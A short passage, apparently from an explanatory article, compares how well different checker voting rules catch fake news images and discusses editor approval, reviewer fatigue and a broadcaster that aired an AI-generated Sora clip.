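| One checker decides | 60% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 65% | 3% |
| Any one checker can stop publication | 94% | 27% |

Giving everyone a veto catches nearly all the fakes but would be unworkable for an agency feed of 60,000 pictures a day. It could work for the few pictures going on a front page, because an editor can usually replace a rejected one. It also lets a lone checker who correctly spots a fake block it, even when the majority would have outvoted them.

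Many newsrooms instead give the final decision to a named editor. The closest experimental evidence is a study by Zhu and colleagues, in which human approval at three fixed points may have reduced failures in AI-assisted research. Someone who approves material all day has a harder job, because nearly all of it is fine and, as AISI notes, it is difficult to stay attentive when failures are rare. ZDF's editors also had the power to stop the report with the Sora clip, but they approved it.
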